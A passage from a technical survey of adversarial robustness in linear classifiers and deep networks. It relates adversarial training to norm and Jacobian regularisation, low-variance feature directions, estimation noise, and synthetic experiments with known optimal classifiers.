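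Weight decay, the usual way to keep weights small, adds λ‖w‖₂² to the average loss. That cost is the same wherever the data lie. The adversarial penalty sits inside the loss, so each training point responds to it differently. Suppose that ε‖w‖* = 1, so the attack takes 1 off every margin. Under the logistic loss, the cost per point is:

| Margin before the attack | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0006 |
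| 2 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.62 |
| −2 | 0.92 |

Most of the penalty comes from points near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, because a point far on the correct side adds almost nothing.

This matters when a linear rule w separates the training data with every margin above ε‖w‖*. Multiplying w by a large number then drives every attacked loss toward zero, so adversarial training puts no limit on the size of the weights, whereas weight decay always does. Tanner and colleagues analyse a training objective that contains both terms, with the attack inside the loss and weight decay outside it.

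### Small budgets

When ε is small, we can replace the loss by its tangent line at each point. Averaging over the data gives

E[g(y w·x − ε‖w‖*)] ≈ E[g(y w·x)] + ε‖w‖* · E[−g′(y w·x)].

This is ordinary training plus a norm penalty whose strength is ε times the average slope of the loss. For the logistic loss, the slope at a point is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label. For the same ε and weight norm, the penalty is therefore larger for an unsure classifier than for a confident and accurate one.

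In the two-coordinate example, the weights that minimise the logistic loss are (4, 40). They again follow Fisher's rule, scaled so that the score equals the log odds. Their ℓ2 norm is about 40.2, and the average slope is 0.0036. At a budget of 0.01, the approximate loss under attack is 0.0081, and the exact value is 0.0082. At a budget of 0.1, the approximate loss is 0.021, less than half the exact value of 0.049.

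The approximation assumes that the slope stays constant while the attack lowers the margin. But a budget of 0.1 lowers every margin by about 4, which multiplies a confident point's slope by up to e⁴, about 55. The approximation is accurate only when ε is well below 1/‖w‖*, which is 0.025 here, a quarter of the narrow coordinate's standard deviation. If w contained only the wide coordinate's weight, 1/‖w‖* would be 0.25.

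### Why low-variance directions cost more

Let vᵢ = wᵢσᵢ, the change in the classifier's score when the i-th coordinate moves by one standard deviation. This measures how much the classifier relies on a coordinate, whatever its units. The ℓ2 norm of the weights is then

‖w‖₂ = √( Σᵢ vᵢ²/σᵢ² ),

so a given amount of reliance costs more in a coordinate with a smaller standard deviation. The weights (4, 40) rely equally on both coordinates, with v = (4, 4), yet dropping the narrow one would reduce the norm from 40.2 to 4.

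Weight decay makes the same directions expensive, because it penalises the same norm. In the Gaussian model we can work out exactly how the two methods compare. Write m for the margin y(w·x) and s for the average slope E[−g′(m)]. Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussian variables, gives

E[g′(m) yx] = μE[g′(m)] + ΣwE[g″(m)].

The left side is the gradient of the average loss. Suppose we add a penalty λ‖w‖₂ outside the loss. Setting the total gradient to zero and dividing by s gives

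(E[g″(m)]/s) Σw = μ − (λ/s) w/‖w‖₂.

So w is parallel to Σ⁻¹(μ − z), where z points along w and has length λ/s. This w gives the robust Bayes classifier for an ℓ2 budget of λ/s, which has ridge-shrunk Fisher weights. Similarly, an ℓ1 penalty gives the soft-thresholding rule for an ℓ∞ budget of λ/s. Weight decay also gives the ℓ2 rule, with a budget of 2λ‖w‖₂/s.

With unlimited Gaussian data, a penalty outside the loss gives the same classifiers as adversarial training, but the two are tuned differently. The budget in adversarial training is set in the units of the input, while the budget that a given λ corresponds to depends on s, which isn't known until the classifier has been fitted. With a finite sample, the two methods can give different classifiers because the margins of individual points matter.

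### Support vector machines and a shared budget

A support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(1 − m, 0), which is zero for margins above 1 and rises with slope 1 below that. The standard version also penalises a norm of the weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this penalty is exactly what an adversary would cause if it had one budget c to share among all the training points:

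max over Σᵢ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c of Σᵢ max(1 − yᵢw·(xᵢ + δᵢ), 0) = Σᵢ max(1 − yᵢw·xᵢ, 0) + c‖w‖*.

The hinge loss has slope at most 1, so a shift of size cᵢ raises a point's loss by at most cᵢ‖w‖*, and all the shifts together raise the total by at most c‖w‖*. The adversary reaches this limit by using the whole budget on one misclassified point, where the hinge loss already has slope 1. The theorem requires training data that no linear rule can separate, so that such a point always exists.

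Adversarial training gives every point its own budget instead. With m training points and a budget of c each, the shifts can total mc, and Xu and colleagues consider the resulting classifiers too conservative. They use this conservatism to explain why, in earlier experiments, ordinary support vector machines often did better than robust ones when the disturbance was random noise. For a small budget ε per point, only points with a margin below 1 add to the penalty, so the penalty is ε‖w‖* times the number of such points.

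Xu and colleagues also point out that a plain ℓ2 penalty assumes a disturbance of the same size in every direction. Practitioners often rescale each feature to the same variance before training, which amounts to assuming that the disturbance is proportional to the feature's spread. In the two-coordinate example, this rescaling removes the penalty's protection. The rescaled coordinates have identical class means and variances, so an ℓ2 penalty of any strength gives them equal weights. In the original units, these weights are proportional to (2, 20), which is the standard classifier. An adversary whose perturbations are bounded in the original units can attack it as easily as before.

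The equivalence extends to kernel methods, which fit a linear rule after mapping the inputs to a larger set of features, but there the adversary perturbs the features instead of the input. Xu and colleagues argued that robustness in the features implies robustness in the input. Forghani and Sadoghi (2013) offered a counterexample to that theorem in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*. The result for linear classifiers doesn't rely on the theorem.

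### Linear regression

In regression, y is a number to predict and the usual loss is the squared residual, (y − w·x)². An adversary can change w·x by up to ε‖w‖* and will always push the prediction away from y, so the worst-case loss is

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖*)² = (y − w·x)² + 2ε‖w‖*|y − w·x| + ε²‖w‖*².

The middle term is a norm penalty whose strength depends on the average size of the residuals. The last term applies even to points that the model fits perfectly, because in regression any change to a perfect prediction adds error.

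Ribeiro and colleagues compare this objective with ridge regression, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₂² to the squared error, and the lasso, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ and sets many weights to exactly zero. In data on 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, the weights from ℓ∞ adversarial training were almost indistinguishable from those of the lasso as the penalty varied. Training against ℓ2 attacks resembled ridge regression, except that a large enough attack budget set every weight to zero.

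Their proof of a match requires centred features, outputs that are never negative, and weights small enough that no prediction exceeds its output. No residual is then negative, and because the features average to zero, the residuals average to the mean output whatever the weights are. The middle term is therefore a fixed multiple of ‖w‖*, and minimising the whole objective gives a lasso solution for ℓ∞ attacks and a ridge solution for ℓ2 attacks. No closed formula links ε to the penalty strength of the lasso or ridge. Without these conditions, the match holds approximately if the features are distributed symmetrically around zero.

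When there are more features than samples, many weight vectors, called interpolators, fit the training data exactly. Ridge regression approaches the interpolator with the smallest ℓ2 norm only as its penalty shrinks to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training returns the interpolator with the smallest dual norm at every budget up to a threshold, a result they had already reported in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*. The threshold has an explicit formula, and beyond it this interpolator is no longer a solution.

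When the weights shrink slightly from a perfect fit, the squared error in ridge regression grows only with the square of the residuals, so a small enough step toward smaller weights always lowers the total loss. In adversarial training, the middle term grows in direct proportion to the residuals, and for small ε this increase is larger than the reduction from the smaller norm.

The change at the threshold can be abrupt. Take a single training point with ‖x‖₂ = 1 and y = 1, and let w = ax. The attacked loss is (|1 − a| + ε|a|)², which is smallest at a = 1 when ε < 1 and at a = 0 when ε > 1. Ridge regression gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which falls smoothly as λ grows. In a simulation with 60 samples and 200 Gaussian features, the training error of adversarial training dropped suddenly to zero at the predicted threshold, while that of ridge regression and the lasso declined gradually.

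The penalty also grows with the noise, because noisier outputs produce larger residuals, which increase the middle term. For the lasso, the right penalty depends on the noise level, which is usually unknown. Ribeiro and colleagues show that ℓ∞ adversarial training achieves the same type of error bound as the lasso with a budget that depends on the features and the sample size but not on the noise level.

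On wheat genetic data with 1,000 features, tuned adversarial training and the tuned lasso clearly beat the minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolator, but the gap mostly closed as the number of features grew. In the experiments with an adversary at test time, the best training budget sometimes differed from the adversary's.

### Deep networks and the Jacobian

A network's weights act on the input through many layers, so there is no single weight vector to penalise. The natural replacement is the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input, where the logits are the raw class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. For a small change v in the input, J(x)v is the approximate change in the logits.

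The (p, q) operator norm of the Jacobian is the largest change in the logits, measured in the ℓq norm, that an input change of ℓp length 1 can cause:

‖J(x)‖_{p,q} = max over ‖v‖_p = 1 of ‖J(x)v‖_q.

For p = q = 2, the operator norm is the matrix's largest singular value, also called the spectral norm. A linear classifier with one output has J(x) = wᵀ at every input, so the operator norm of J(x) is the dual norm ‖w‖*.

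Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, studied networks of ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into cells and is exactly linear within each one. They considered a training objective that adds to the ordinary loss λ times the largest ℓq distance between the logits of an input and those of a perturbed version of it.

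If the whole ball of allowed perturbations around x lies inside one cell, a perturbation δ changes the logits by exactly J(x)δ. The largest possible change is then ε‖J(x)‖_{p,q}, so the objective is the ordinary training loss plus a penalty on the operator norm of J(x).

Their theorem also covers the algorithm that finds the perturbation. Projected gradient ascent, the usual attack, repeatedly steps along a gradient and moves the result back inside the ball. As the step size goes to infinity, each new perturbation depends only on the latest gradient, and the updates match those of the power method, a standard way to find the largest singular value of a matrix by multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose in turn.

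The proof covers p and q equal to 1, 2 or ∞. Computing the norm exactly is NP-hard for some of these pairs, including p = ∞ with q = 2. For those pairs, the theorem shows that two approximate searches are equivalent.

Roth and colleagues call the penalty data-dependent because J(x) varies with the input. In the linear identity, the norm ‖w‖* is the same at every point, and the dependence on the data comes from the slope of the loss. In the theorem's objective the strength λε is fixed, so the penalty applies in full even to a point that the network already classifies safely. For a linear classifier with one output, this objective reduces to the loss plus a norm penalty outside it. With unlimited Gaussian data, minimizing it gives the robust Bayes classifier for a budget of λε/s, which generally differs from ε.

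### Experiments on CIFAR-10

Roth and colleagues trained a convolutional network with seven layers and a larger one, WRN-28-10, on CIFAR-10. They compared adversarial training with a direct penalty on the operator norm of the Jacobian at the training images. A third method, global spectral regularisation, penalises the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix without reference to the data. The ℓ2 budget was 1.75 and the ℓ∞ budget 8/255, chosen as the smallest that fooled the ordinary network on almost every image. Accuracy on unaltered test images was:

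| Training method | Seven-layer network | WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 83.6% | 91.8% |
| Jacobian penalty, (2, 2) norm | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.9% | not trained |
| Jacobian penalty, (∞, 2) norm | 83.0% | not trained |
| Global spectral regularisation | 81.5% | not trained |

The close agreement in this table is not evidence for the theorem, because Roth and colleagues tuned the penalties to match the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy. The networks' performance under attack does test the theorem. Networks with the Jacobian penalty were as robust as adversarially trained ones across a range of attack sizes, and both were far more robust than the standard network. Global regularisation reduced clean accuracy by 12 points and added little robustness. It limits how sharply the network can change everywhere in the input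 space, including regions that contain no images.

Measurements of the Jacobian also support this. On 200 test images and their perturbed versions, adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty both reduced the singular values substantially, while global regularisation left them almost unchanged. Adversarial perturbations aligned most closely with the singular vectors of the largest singular values. Mixing adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty in varying proportions gave similar accuracy.

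The theorem covers only distances between logits, but the networks in the experiments trained against perturbations that raise the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification. The agreement is therefore an empirical finding about cross-entropy, and the evidence for it comes from attacks that use the same gradient-ascent method as the training.

### Where the equivalence weakens

Practical budgets are too large to meet the strict condition that the budget ball lies within one cell. Roth and colleagues measured how far the activations of the layer before the logits departed from the linear prediction as the perturbation grew. In networks trained adversarially or with the Jacobian penalty, the departure stayed small up to the training budget, even in the adversarial direction. These networks also had larger cells around test images, but not around random points in the input space.

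The standard network departed from linearity much sooner, and its largest singular value grew sharply a short distance from the image. So the approximation is best in networks that robust training has already made nearly linear. It is probably worse early in training, when the network still resembles a standard one, but Roth and colleagues report these measurements only for finished networks.

For every training method, the alignment between adversarial perturbations and the top singular vector fell as the budget grew. Roth and colleagues leave open how to extend the proof across cell boundaries. The effect of crossing a boundary depends on the weights and on which units are active, so a general bound is hard to prove.

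Curvature also limits forms of training that need less computation. Penalising the input gradient of the loss, or training on perturbations from a single gradient step, uses only the slope at the original image. Neither protects well against multi-step attacks. Roth and colleagues explain this through the power method, in which one gradient step corresponds to a single iteration and usually doesn't reach the top singular vector. The problem doesn't arise in a linear classifier with one output, because the gradient is the only singular vector.

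*Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) supports the link between adversarial training and smoother networks by measuring how sharply a network's internal representations bend. Adversarial training reduced this curvature in ResNet-50, a standard image network, to below that of the input data, and stronger training attacks reduced it further. A version of the network designed to tolerate small shifts of the image reduced it only slightly. Because the paper measures the curvature of the representations and not of the loss, it doesn't test the equivalence directly.

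For classifiers that are not even approximately linear, we can replace the norm penalty with a geometric one. Robust error exceeds clean error by the probability of drawing a correctly classified point within ε of the decision boundary. For small ε, this probability is roughly ε times the length of the boundary, with each stretch weighted by the density of correctly classified points along it.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) bounds how far adversarial training moves the decision region from the most accurate one, without assuming linearity. The distance is at most of order √ε in general, and at most of order ε if the original boundary is regular enough.

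The order of growth leaves out the constant, which can be large when the variances are unequal. In the two-coordinate example, the robust boundary crosses x₁ = 2, the wide coordinate's class mean, at a point that moves away from the standard boundary as the ℓ2 budget grows. Its distance from the standard boundary is 0.010 at a budget of 0.01, 0.19 at 0.1, and about 1.0 at 0.2, so it starts out about equal to the budget and then grows much faster.

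The paper also extends its rates to training on a finite sample, with at most about 1/ε³ᵈ samples in d dimensions. At ε = 0.1, that bound is a million samples in two dimensions and 10⁹²¹⁶ in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

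## What changes when the covariance is learned from samples

A learner with unlimited data puts a large weight on a low-variance direction only if that direction helps to predict the label. With a limited sample, a learner can also put a large weight on a low-variance direction that doesn't help. The weight along such a direction hardly affects the classifier's output on ordinary data, so the sample barely constrains it, and estimation noise can push it far from its best value. More data removes the weight caused by noise but keeps the weight that helps to predict the label.

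### Tilting the boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, describe the accidental weight geometrically. They start from the nearest-centroid classifier, which labels each point by the closer class mean, so its weight vector is parallel to the difference between the means. For any other linear classifier, they measure the deviation angle between its weights and that difference. If the boundary passes halfway between the class means, its distance from each mean is ‖μ‖₂ times the cosine of this angle. When the angle is near 90°, the boundary lies very close to the data.

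To tilt a boundary, pick a direction perpendicular to the class-mean difference and rotate the weight vector toward it. If the data don't vary at all in that direction, every point keeps its label, however far the rotation goes short of a right angle. If they vary a little, a few labels change. For a Gaussian cloud centred on the boundary, with variance v along the original weights and v′ along the new direction, a rotation from angle θ₁ to θ₂ changes the labels of a share

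(1/π) · [ arctan(√(v′/v) tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v′/v) tan θ₁) ]

of the points. With v = 1 and v′ = 10⁻⁶, a rotation from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels, yet the distance from the class means to the boundary falls to 16% of what it was.

Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, did this to a logistic regression classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST. They found the direction u in which the training images vary least, which they expected to lie in the outer pixels that no digit reaches. They then replaced the weights w with w + ku for five values of k between 0 and 100. All five classifiers misclassified 2.0% of test images, but the perturbation needed to turn a 3 into a 7 shrank as k increased. The same operation on the first layer of a four-layer network for house numbers left its accuracy at 92.0% and cut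 the median ℓ2 length of a successful perturbation from 1.5 to 0.067.

In both cases the researchers added the weight by hand. To see whether training adds it too, Tanay and Griffin fitted support vector machines to the 3s and 7s at seven levels of regularisation. The deviation angle rose from about 4° at the strongest regularisation to 83° at the weakest, and test error was lowest in between. At the three weakest levels, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the weights moved into directions where the images vary little. The weights never moved into directions where the images don't vary at all, which can't help fit any training point.

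### Telling the two causes apart

The same deviation angle can come from informative tilt or from noise. In the two-coordinate example, Fisher's rule makes an angle of 78.6° with the class-mean difference, and all of the tilt is informative. With μ = (2, 0) and the same covariance, the best classifier has no tilt, so a classifier at that angle would be tilted entirely by noise.

Tanay and Griffin therefore compare classifiers with the same error rate and call the one with the smallest deviation angle optimal. In the two-class Gaussian model, this classifier minimises wᵀΣw + c‖w‖₂² for a fixed w·μ, so w is proportional to (Σ + cI)⁻¹μ. Varying c gives the same ridge-shrunk rules that are best under ℓ2 attack, from the class-mean difference to Fisher's rule. Tilting beyond Fisher's angle does not improve accuracy.

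Tanay and Griffin suspected that the adversarial examples of deep networks come from this kind of overfitting, because the perturbations look like noise, as they had in an overfitted linear classifier. In 95% of that classifier's training images, one half was random pixels and the other half was all black or all white. The other 5% were entirely random. A regularised support vector machine stayed within 3° of the class-mean difference. Without regularisation, it fitted every training image, including the random ones, and was 87° away. The resemblance is suggestive, but Tanay and Griffin didn't test the hypothesis on a network.

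### Why inverting an estimated covariance inflates noise

Fisher's rule needs Σ⁻¹μ, and a learner with n samples has only the estimates Σ̂ and μ̂. If we rescale every coordinate to variance 1, the sampling errors are of similar size in all of them. Converting the weights back to the original units divides each one by σᵢ. For a diagonal Σ and n much larger than d, the result is

standard error of ŵᵢ ≈ √(1 + s² + μᵢ²/σᵢ²) / (σᵢ√n), where s² = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

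The 1 under the root comes from estimating the mean and the other terms from estimating the covariance.

If μ = (2, 0) and Σ = diag(1, 0.01), the narrow coordinate has no class signal and its correct weight is 0. With 100 samples, the standard error of that weight is 2.2, larger than the weight of 2 on the wide coordinate. If the narrow weight is off by one standard error, the clean error rises only from 2.28% to 2.34%, but the robust error at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 rises from 6.7% to 10.7%.

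The effect adds up over many narrow coordinates. With 1,000 samples and 100 narrow coordinates that carry no signal, the estimated Fisher rule has a clean error of about 3%. An adversary with the same budget of 0.5 makes it misclassify nearly half of all points.

Preprocessing can have the same effect as inverting Σ̂. Tanay and Griffin rescaled the MNIST images before fitting a regularised support vector machine, then converted the weights back to pixels. Giving every pixel the same variance lowered the test error slightly, to 1.2%, but the deviation angle was about 86°. Whitening, which rescales every principal component to the same variance, gave an error of 1.5% and an angle of almost exactly 90°. Rounding errors had left a trace of variance in components that should have had none, and whitening magnified it. A perturbation of length about 10⁻¹⁸ could then change a label. The regulariser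 couldn't prevent this because rescaling the inputs removes its protection, as in the two-coordinate example.

### The plug-in estimator

A learner who knows the adversary's budget can estimate the robust Bayes rule instead of Fisher's. The method of Dan and colleagues has three steps:

1. Estimate μ̂ as the average of yx over the sample, and Σ̂ as the average of xxᵀ minus μ̂μ̂ᵀ.
2. Find the shift ẑ within the budget that minimises (μ̂ − ẑ)ᵀΣ̂⁻¹(μ̂ − ẑ).
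3. Use the weights ŵ = Σ̂⁻¹(μ̂ − ẑ).

For an ℓ2 budget this gives (Σ̂ + ĉI)⁻¹μ̂. The constant ĉ that protects a known narrow direction also reduces the noise in its estimated weight. In the example with μ = (2, 0), 100 samples and a budget of 0.5, the standard error of the weight on the narrow direction falls from 2.2 to 0.05, while the weight on the wide direction is 1.5.

Let r be the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, the Mahalanobis distance between the class means after the adversary's best shift. Dan and colleagues prove that the estimator's robust error exceeds the lowest possible robust error by at most an amount of order

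exp(−r²/8) · r · d/n.

The estimates μ̂ and Σ̂ are off by amounts of order √(d/n). The excess error shrinks faster, at rate d/n, because near the minimum it grows with the square of the error in the weights.

The condition number doesn't appear in the bound because Dan and colleagues measure the errors of both estimates in Mahalanobis units, in which a narrow direction is no harder to estimate than a wide one. The shift ẑ then accounts for the units in which the adversary's perturbation is measured. With the hundred uninformative narrow coordinates and 1,000 samples, the first-order terms in their proof limit the estimator's robust error to about 8%, compared with nearly 50% for the estimated Fisher rule.

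They also prove a lower bound of order exp(−(1/8 + o(1))r²) · d/n on the worst-case excess error of any estimator, so no method can do much better across all problems with the same r. The proof takes each ordinary classification problem and moves the class means apart by exactly the amount the adversary can undo, which gives an adversarial problem that is at least as hard to learn.

An attack therefore slows learning as well as raising the lowest possible error. In the two-coordinate example, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 reduces r from 5.66 to 3.08, which makes the factor exp(−r²/8) about 17 times larger.

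Dan and colleagues tested the plug-in estimator in 50 dimensions against an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, with between 50 and 12,800 samples. They compared it with the classifier of Schmidt and colleagues, the sign of x·μ̂. The plug-in estimator's excess error kept falling as the number of samples grew, while the other classifier's levelled off above zero, because that classifier converges to a rule that ignores the adversary. All the variances in this simulation were equal, so it doesn't test the claim that the condition number is irrelevant.

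### When samples and dimension grow together

The d/n rate applies when samples greatly outnumber dimensions. For images and other high-dimensional data, n may be only a few times d, and then the estimates stay noisy however large both become. The proportional limit models this case by letting n and d go to infinity at a fixed ratio.

Fisher's rule with estimated parameters has an exact formula in this limit. If γ = d/n is below 1, its clean error is Φ(−t), where

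t = √(1 − γ) · s² / √(s² + γ).

With s = 2, the clean error is 2.3% when γ is close to 0, 3.0% at γ = 0.1 and 9.1% at γ = 0.5. It approaches 50% as γ approaches 1. The variances affect the clean error only through s, so clean accuracy does not measure the noise in the narrow directions.

Adversarial training has no such closed form, because its weights are the solution to an optimisation problem. But in high dimensions, the classifier's errors depend on a few summary numbers that stop fluctuating from sample to sample. Tanner and colleagues compute these numbers for any decreasing convex loss by solving eight equations in eight unknowns, instead of optimising over all d weights. Two of the numbers measure how well the learned weights align with the true rule and how much the classifier's score varies over the data. Two more measure how far the training and test attacks can move that score.

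By their account, several earlier analyses covered parts of this problem. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi studied the tradeoff between clean and robust error for Gaussian classes. Taheri and colleagues allowed correlated features with unequal variances, and compared the error of adversarial training with the lowest possible error. Tanner and colleagues add attacks and defences that treat directions unequally.

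### The block feature model

Their block feature model divides the d coordinates into groups. Each group has four numbers:

- the variance ψ of its coordinates;
- its importance t, the average squared weight of its coordinates in the true rule;
- the attack strength Υ, which sets how far the adversary can move its coordinates;
- the defence strength Δ, which sets how far the simulated adversary moves them during training.

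The data form a single Gaussian cloud. The label y of each point x is the sign of the sum of θ₀·x/√d and Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ, where θ₀ is the true weight vector. Usefulness and robustness are Goh's two averages, computed for the score θ₀·x/√d without scaling it to variance one.

With a single group, the equations simplify when data are plentiful. The next table applies them to three of the paper's settings, with an attack budget of 0.2, Υ = 1 and τ = 0.05:

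| Variance ψ | Importance t | Usefulness | Robustness | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 1.6% | 22% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 1.6% | 11% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.31 | 0.8% | 11% |

The features in the top two rows are equally useful, but the narrower one loses twice as many points to the attack. The bottom two rows have the same error under attack, although their robustness differs by a factor of two. The size of the attack in standard deviations, 0.2/√ψ, determines this error almost entirely, so Goh's scaled version of robustness predicts it better than the unscaled version.

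Adversarial training can't improve any of these limits. Tanner and colleagues prove that with one group, the training budget changes both errors by at most a constant times d/n. The learned weights converge to the direction of θ₀ whatever the budget.

With two groups of different variance, the choice of defence has a lasting effect. Tanner and colleagues simulated groups with variances of 5 and 0.2 and an attack that treated both equally. They trained one classifier that protected the wide group more, one that protected both equally and one that protected the narrow group more. Increasing the protection of the narrow group raised the clean error and left fewer correctly classified points within reach of the attack, but it didn't always reduce the total error under attack.

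A proposition in the paper describes this exchange for small changes in the defence. According to the proposition, moving protection toward the narrow group lowers the error under attack whenever the attack is weak enough. This can't be right, because as the attack budget goes to zero, the error under attack approaches the clean error, which rises by the same proposition. Judging by the signs in the paper's appendix, the printed condition applies to moving protection toward the wide group. Extra protection for the narrow group lowers the error under attack only if the attack is strong enough.

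### Directions that cost nothing to defend

An adversary that can perturb inputs only along one direction u moves the classifier's score by an amount proportional to the weight along u. If θ₀ has no component along u, a learner can set that weight to zero and keep the most accurate rule. Raising the training budget then lowers the error under attack to the clean error. If u lines up with θ₀, the learner can't set the weight to zero without losing accuracy, and a single intermediate training budget gives the lowest error under attack. Tanner and colleagues found both patterns when they solved their equations for attacks concentrated on each kind of direction.

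In the two-class Gaussian model, Σ⁻¹μ corresponds to θ₀, so defending a direction doesn't reduce clean accuracy if the direction is perpendicular to Fisher's weights. Being perpendicular to the class-mean difference isn't enough, because Fisher's rule may still use the direction to cancel noise. Defending the hundred uninformative narrow coordinates doesn't reduce clean accuracy, and with a limited sample it improves clean accuracy by removing noise.

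### The case for uniform protection

A learner usually doesn't know which directions are fragile, but Tanner and colleagues argue that protecting all directions equally still works well. Uniform protection automatically acts most strongly in the narrow directions and barely affects the wide ones. In the two-class model with known μ and Σ, uniform protection with the same budget as the adversary is optimal against an ℓ2 attack.

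They also tried different defences on linear classifiers for images, after converting the images to principal components. The CIFAR-10 task was to separate cars from trucks. An ordinary classifier had an error of 7.5% on the training images and 22.3% on the test images, and an attack on all components raised the test error to 26.5%. An attack on only the components they had labelled non-robust raised it just as much, while an attack on the others had almost no effect. This split is weak evidence, since they chose the cutoff by hand so that the non-robust components would explain most of the increase in error.

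The clean errors after adversarial training are more informative. Uniform protection lowered the clean error on cars and trucks to 19.5%, and protection in inverse proportion to each component's variance lowered it to 19.7%. Protection in proportion to the variance left it at 22.1%. If the low-variance weights had been useful for classification, shrinking them should have raised the clean error. The large gap between training and test error also suggests that many of these weights were noise. On Fashion-MNIST, where the ordinary classifier had a test error of only 4.0%, the three defences gave almost the same clean error.

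With a limited sample, adversarial training has effects that weight decay cannot reproduce. In a simulation with equal variances, Tanner and colleagues tuned the weight decay for the lowest clean error at each sample size, and the error still depended on the perturbation budget used in training.

### Power-law variances

The variances of natural images fall off roughly as a power of their rank, and the block feature model can represent this with one coordinate per group. Tanner and colleagues set the i-th variance to i^(−β) before normalising. With β = 1.5 and plenty of data, adversarial training again raised the clean error and moved points out of the attack's reach, with mixed effects on the total error. When they held usefulness fixed and increased β, fewer features were robust because the variances fell faster.

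### Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

A large enough perturbation can move a point across the true boundary, which changes the correct label and would fool even a perfect classifier. Tanner and colleagues therefore define a class-preserving error, which counts only perturbations that change the classifier's prediction without changing the label that θ₀ would give. In their simulations, this error lies between the clean error and the ordinary error under attack. As the sample grows, the learned weights line up with θ₀, few such perturbations remain, and the class-preserving error falls to the clean error.

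The power-law case shows how many samples this can take. Consider the two-class model with 1,000 coordinates and variances i^(−β). Only the first coordinate carries any signal, with a class mean of ±2. A learner estimates Fisher's rule from 10,000 samples. The adversary leaves the first coordinate alone, so it never changes which label is more probable. It attacks only through the noise in the other 999 weights. The proportional limit gives the ℓ2 budget at which this attack cancels the average margin, so that the classifier gets half of the points wrong:

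| Exponent β | Smallest variance | Clean error | Budget for 50% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.0% | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 3.0% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 3.0% | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.00003 | 3.0% | 0.05 |

With equal variances, the adversary would do better to attack the informative coordinate, whose class mean is only 2 from the boundary. At β = 1.5, a perturbation about 2% as long as a typical input is enough, and it carries no information about the label. Raising the required perturbation size to 0.5 would take about a million samples.

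With unlimited data, all these attacks disappear because the learned rule is Fisher's rule, and any shift that changes its prediction also changes which label is more probable. By this standard, Fisher's rule has no class-preserving attacks in the two-coordinate example either, even though an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 makes it wrong on 77% of points. The result depends on who decides the true label. A person who looks only at the wide coordinate would see no change after a shift of 0.4 in the narrow one, and would call the new prediction a mistake.

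### Simulations and their limits

The exact formulas work at moderate sizes in simulations. Tanner and colleagues trained classifiers on Gaussian data with 1,000 dimensions, and the averages over 20 runs agreed well with the formulas. Adversarial training with a single gradient step, which takes less computation, gave similar curves.

These runs draw their data from the model the theory assumes, so they can't show whether the model describes images. The single Gaussian cloud is densest where the true boundary passes through it. In the top row of the one-group table, 22% of points lie within reach of an attack less than 1% as long as a typical input in 1,000 dimensions. Classes with a gap between them would lose far fewer points to the same attack.

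A linear classifier also has one weight for each direction, and the data may or may not constrain that weight. A deep network builds its own features, so a direction with little variance among the pixels may have a lot of variance in a later layer. Tanay and Griffin found that regularisation after a simple linear rescaling of the inputs didn't protect against changes to the original pixels. A network rescales its inputs at every layer, and they noted that nobody yet knew how to regularise deep networks effectively.

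## Controlled experiments on trained networks

A network that fails under adversarial attack may be using fragile patterns that do predict the label, or it may have learned a worse rule than the best one possible for the data. Researchers can't tell which from ordinary image datasets, because nobody knows the best classifier for them. They have therefore generated data from known distributions, and have edited real images so that only some of their patterns still predict the label.

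### Synthetic images with a known best classifier

Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, generated images of faces and digits from Gaussian clouds. They split a collection of photographs by an attribute, such as smiling or not smiling, and fitted a separate mixture of factor analysers to each group. This model describes a class as a set of Gaussian clouds with covariances of the form AAᵀ + σ²I. The matrix A has 10 columns for faces and 6 for digits, so each cloud spreads widely in only a few directions and has the small variance σ² in all the others. Many such flat clouds can approximate a curved surface.

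The fitted models generated new training and test images for 12 tasks based on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and three based on MNIST. Because each class's density is known, the most accurate possible classifier could be computed, and it was right on almost every image. The synthetic faces are slightly blurred but realistic. Networks trained on them scored only about five points lower on real photographs than networks trained on real photographs.

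### When the best classifier is robust

In the symmetric version of each dataset, every cloud has the same small σ of 0.01. Richardson and Weiss prove that if the clouds are also equally wide and those within a class are well separated, then as σ shrinks to zero, the best classifier gives each image the class of the nearest flat cloud. If the flat clouds of different classes are at least D apart, a perturbation shorter than D/2 can't change which class is nearest. The best classifier then withstands all such perturbations for almost every image, however many pixels the images have.

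This classifier ignores where an image lies within its cloud and uses only the low-variance directions. Fisher's rule does nearly the same in the two-coordinate example, so the theorem doesn't rule out the problem there. If we shrink the variance of the narrow coordinate to zero and keep the class means at ±0.2 in that coordinate, the two classes become parallel lines 0.4 apart. The theorem then guarantees robustness only to perturbations shorter than 0.2.

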